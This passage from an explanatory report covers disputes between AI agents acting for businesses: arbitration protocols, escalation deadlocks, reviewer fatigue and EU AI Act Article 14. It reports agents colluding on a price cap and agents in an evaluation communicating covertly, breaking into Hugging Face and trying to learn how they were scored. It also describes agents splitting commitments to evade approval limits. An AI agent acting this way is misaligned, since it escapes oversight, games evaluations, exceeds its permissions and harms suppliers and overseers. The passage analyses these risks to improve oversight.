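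If the agent had not noticed, the hotel would have received the full $250 unless the principal objected. For transactions up to $1,000, ADRP gives the principal 72 hours to object and counts silence as approval, so a false agreement becomes final unless the principal checks the result.

The filing fee is meant to deter weak claims. It is generally 10% of the transaction's value, and the winner gets it back. If a loser forfeits all of it, and there are no other costs, filing is worthwhile whenever

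chance of winning × value > chance of losing × 10% of value

A claim is worth filing if it has more than about a 9% chance of success. Because the fee is capped at $1,000, a claim on a $100,000 transaction needs only about a 1% chance. The fee therefore offers little protection against agents that look for anything worth contesting, although their principals must still file the claims.

Stone also suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over 30 days. In the delivery example, the buyer and the supplier could each file 50 disputes a day. With a correlation of 0.3, their agents disagree about 1,260 deliveries a day, so at least 1,160 of those disagreements could not become formal disputes. The limit would keep the queue short but would not select the most important cases.

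A ruling on a small dispute could also become final without a human seeing it. Principals can label a condition "human_review_required", but the draft still sends disputes about that condition to the AI tier if $1,000 or less is at stake. The loser can appeal once, to a larger panel, but the draft does not require that panel to include a human for small disputes. The draft also has conflicting rules for when arbitrators miss their deadline. One passage refunds the buyer, while another recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel.

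Stone requires a 90-day pilot before general release. The pilot has to test, among other things, whether principals will write clear enough conditions and whether the arbitrators can meet their deadlines. Until it has run, the $1,000 threshold is only a guess about where human judgement becomes worth paying for.

### Recording a deal without stopping it

The Legal Context Protocol applies before a dispute arises. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the seller publishes its terms and the payment record includes a hash of them. If the parties later disagree about what the terms were, either can recalculate the hash from its own copy and compare it with the recorded one. The association runs the project with the company Integra Ledger, and the project's founding contributors include Google and IBM.

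Whether the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) ever sends a deal to a human depends on the buyer. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that LCP halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association says that LCP does not slow or block a transaction. The two accounts are consistent if the halt comes from the buyer's own rules, which LCP's pre-launch advisory page, *Buyer Policy*, describes separately. According to LCP's *The Standard*, a service only has to publish a file that gives the location of its terms.

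The advisory page suggests asking a human when a commitment exceeds a set amount, when the counterparty is new, or when the terms name an unfamiliar jurisdiction or arbitration body. In Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a proposed commitment of $25,000 a year exceeds the principal's $10,000 limit, so the agent must wait for a person to read and approve the terms. None of these triggers requires a disagreement, so a deal can go to a human even when both agents agree to it.

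They have gaps, though. An agent could split the $25,000 into three smaller commitments unless the buyer also limits the total. The advisory page lets a "supervisor agent" approve in place of a person, and a supervisor running on the same model might repeat the first agent's mistake.

Legal Context Protocol (LCP) leaves the choice of arbitration, escrow or returns process to the parties, according to its *Level 4* page, and does not decide disputes itself. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*, which appears to be an earlier draft, let sellers settle disputes automatically below a sum they chose and required access to a human-mediated process above it.

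Disputes could go through a process that always involves a person. The American Arbitration Association's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center — Additional Terms of Use* (2025) describes an arbitration service in which an AI summarises the case and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. However, the arbitrator may read the AI's draft before forming an opinion, a worry Mello and colleagues also raised about doctors who review insurance denials.

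### When each agent waits for the other

Two companies can each have a sensible escalation rule and still leave a dispute unresolved. Suppose the buyer's agent calls a human only after the supplier's agent gives a final refusal, and the supplier's agent calls one only after the buyer's agent rejects a final offer. If the supplier's agent keeps rewording its offer without calling it final, and the buyer's agent keeps asking for more, neither agent calls a human. Anyone reading either company's logs would see a polite, active conversation.

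In *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots*, Pan describes a similar case in which a customer's purchasing agent and a company's support agent exchange messages about an invoice eleven times and then stop. Nobody notices until the customer's finance chief asks about the missing credit. Pan names no companies, so the story is better read as an illustration than a documented incident.

The explanation is plausible because many customer-service systems escalate when a customer sounds angry, repeats a question or asks for a person, and an agent may do none of these things. Zhu and colleagues observed a simpler deadlock in their experiments, where some buyers' agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its lowest price. This deadlock was most common among weaker models with small budgets.

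Involving a human at only one company may not help. If only the supplier's agent escalates, the supplier's employee ends up arguing with the buyer's agent, and nobody at the buyer knows that the agent's instructions need changing. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a control component that the agent cannot switch off. It pauses the agent until a designated person decides, and contacts the next person on a list if the first does not respond. But pausing one company's agent does not oblige the other company to involve anyone, and Sato lists escalation across organisations as an open issue.

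Pan recommends that the contract require both companies to involve a human after a set number of messages or hours. The agents would record the escalation somewhere both companies can see it. Pan also suggests checking whether the range of proposed solutions is shrinking, since two agents can exchange many messages and still make progress.

A time limit also gives whichever side holds the disputed $1,000, buyer or supplier, an incentive to have its agent stall until the deadline. Holding the money in escrow, as ADRP does, removes most of this incentive. The contract should also specify what happens to the money if the humans disagree, or they will be deadlocked as the agents were.

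Some issues should go to a human before agents reach a deadlock. Pan would let agents settle small refunds themselves but require human approval for contract changes. Pan would not let agents negotiate about security incidents, data deletion or allegations of harm.

### When the agreement is the harm

No procedure that depends on an objection would catch the price-cap scenario that PYMNTS raised, in which several buyers' agents agree on the most they will pay. Suppose a supplier makes a part for $60, and competition among five buyers has pushed the price to $90. The buyers' agents then agree to pay no more than $70. If they buy 10,000 parts a month between them, the supplier loses $200,000 a month, but the buyers' managers have no reason to object because their agents appear to have negotiated well.

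The supplier's agent may accept $70 because that price still covers the cost. Each sale is then an agreed deal, as is the buyers' pact behind it. LCP would preserve the terms of each sale but not the buyers' conversation. Under ADRP, only the principals to a transaction can be parties to a dispute, so the supplier could contest a sale but would have no standing to contest the pact.

Competing buyers who fix the price they will pay generally break US antitrust law, but this can be hard to detect. A regulator might notice that five buyers' highest offers fell to the same figure in the same week, but five copies of one model with the same market data could arrive at that figure without communicating. The agents' messages would help show whether they colluded. A company can therefore keep its agents' messages to competitors and send any discussion of prices to a human, even if the agents agree.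 Bansal and colleagues cite earlier two-agent studies that demonstrated collusion.

Agents can also cooperate against the people who run them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

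That leaves about 500 agents that communicated but did not join. The counts alone do not show whether any of them objected, or whether an objection reached a person who could have stopped the evaluation. Both questions matter to anyone relying on agents to watch each other, because declining to take part does not protect anyone if nobody hears about it. An objection posted only on the agents' own board would not have been an escalation.

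This kind of cooperation also undermines the halving search and debate, which need at least one honest agent with a reason to expose the other. Adding agents does not help if they can talk privately and share a goal. A company that uses agents to check each other should give each one a direct route to a human that the others cannot block. It should also sample the agents' messages at random, because agents that all agree will not use that route.

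### What happens when people approve too much

Sending more cases to people does not guarantee more oversight. In an illustrative case from Sato, a purchasing agent sends one manager 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. The manager spends 45 seconds on early requests and less than three seconds on later ones. The proposed system detects the change, blocks further approvals and imposes a 30-minute break.

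The break might restore the manager's attention, but if requests kept arriving at the same pace, about 16 more would be waiting when the manager returned. A three-second approval is not always careless, since 20 nearly identical orders for printer paper need little thought. Response time can therefore indicate a problem, but a company also has to check the decisions.

The approval rate is also a poor measure of review quality. Suppose 95% of an agent's requests are sound. A reviewer who approves all of those and catches 80% of the bad ones will approve 96% of requests, which is close to the 100% rate of a reviewer who approves everything without reading. Testing reviewers on cases with known answers would reveal the difference.

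Sending every request to a human reviewer can be less safe than sending only the riskiest, because a reviewer with more to read may catch fewer mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent produces 200 requests a day, ten of them bad, and that six of the bad ones are among the 20 that look riskiest. A reviewer who carefully reads only those 20 and catches 80% of their errors will stop about five bad requests. If the same person skims all 200 and catches 10% of the errors, they will stop one.

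Experienced users of Claude Code already rely less than new users on approving each step, and more on interrupting the agent. Project Deal went further and required no approvals. The people its agents represented were broadly satisfied, including those whose agents had got them worse prices, so satisfaction is not good evidence of effective oversight.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

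Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is going wrong, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

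The Act requires human oversight that fits the risk, the context and how independently the system acts, but it does not generally require a person to approve every decision. The rules are stricter when biometrics are used to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not prescribe a particular trigger either. Sato presents the Human Escalation Mechanism as the technical specification that Article 14 needs, but this is Sato's interpretation, and the draft states that it is not legal advice. A pause button would help a company meet the duty to let people intervene, but it would do little about automation bias if the person pressing "approve" no longer read what they were approving.

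Most agents that order supplies or check deliveries would probably fall outside Article 14, because it covers only high-risk uses. These include hiring, credit scoring, certain decisions about insurance and public benefits, and some uses of AI to help apply the law to the facts in alternative dispute resolution. An AI arbitrator could therefore be high-risk in the EU even when the agents in the dispute are not. The first version of ADRP avoids this question because it is limited to US businesses.

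Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on either timetable.
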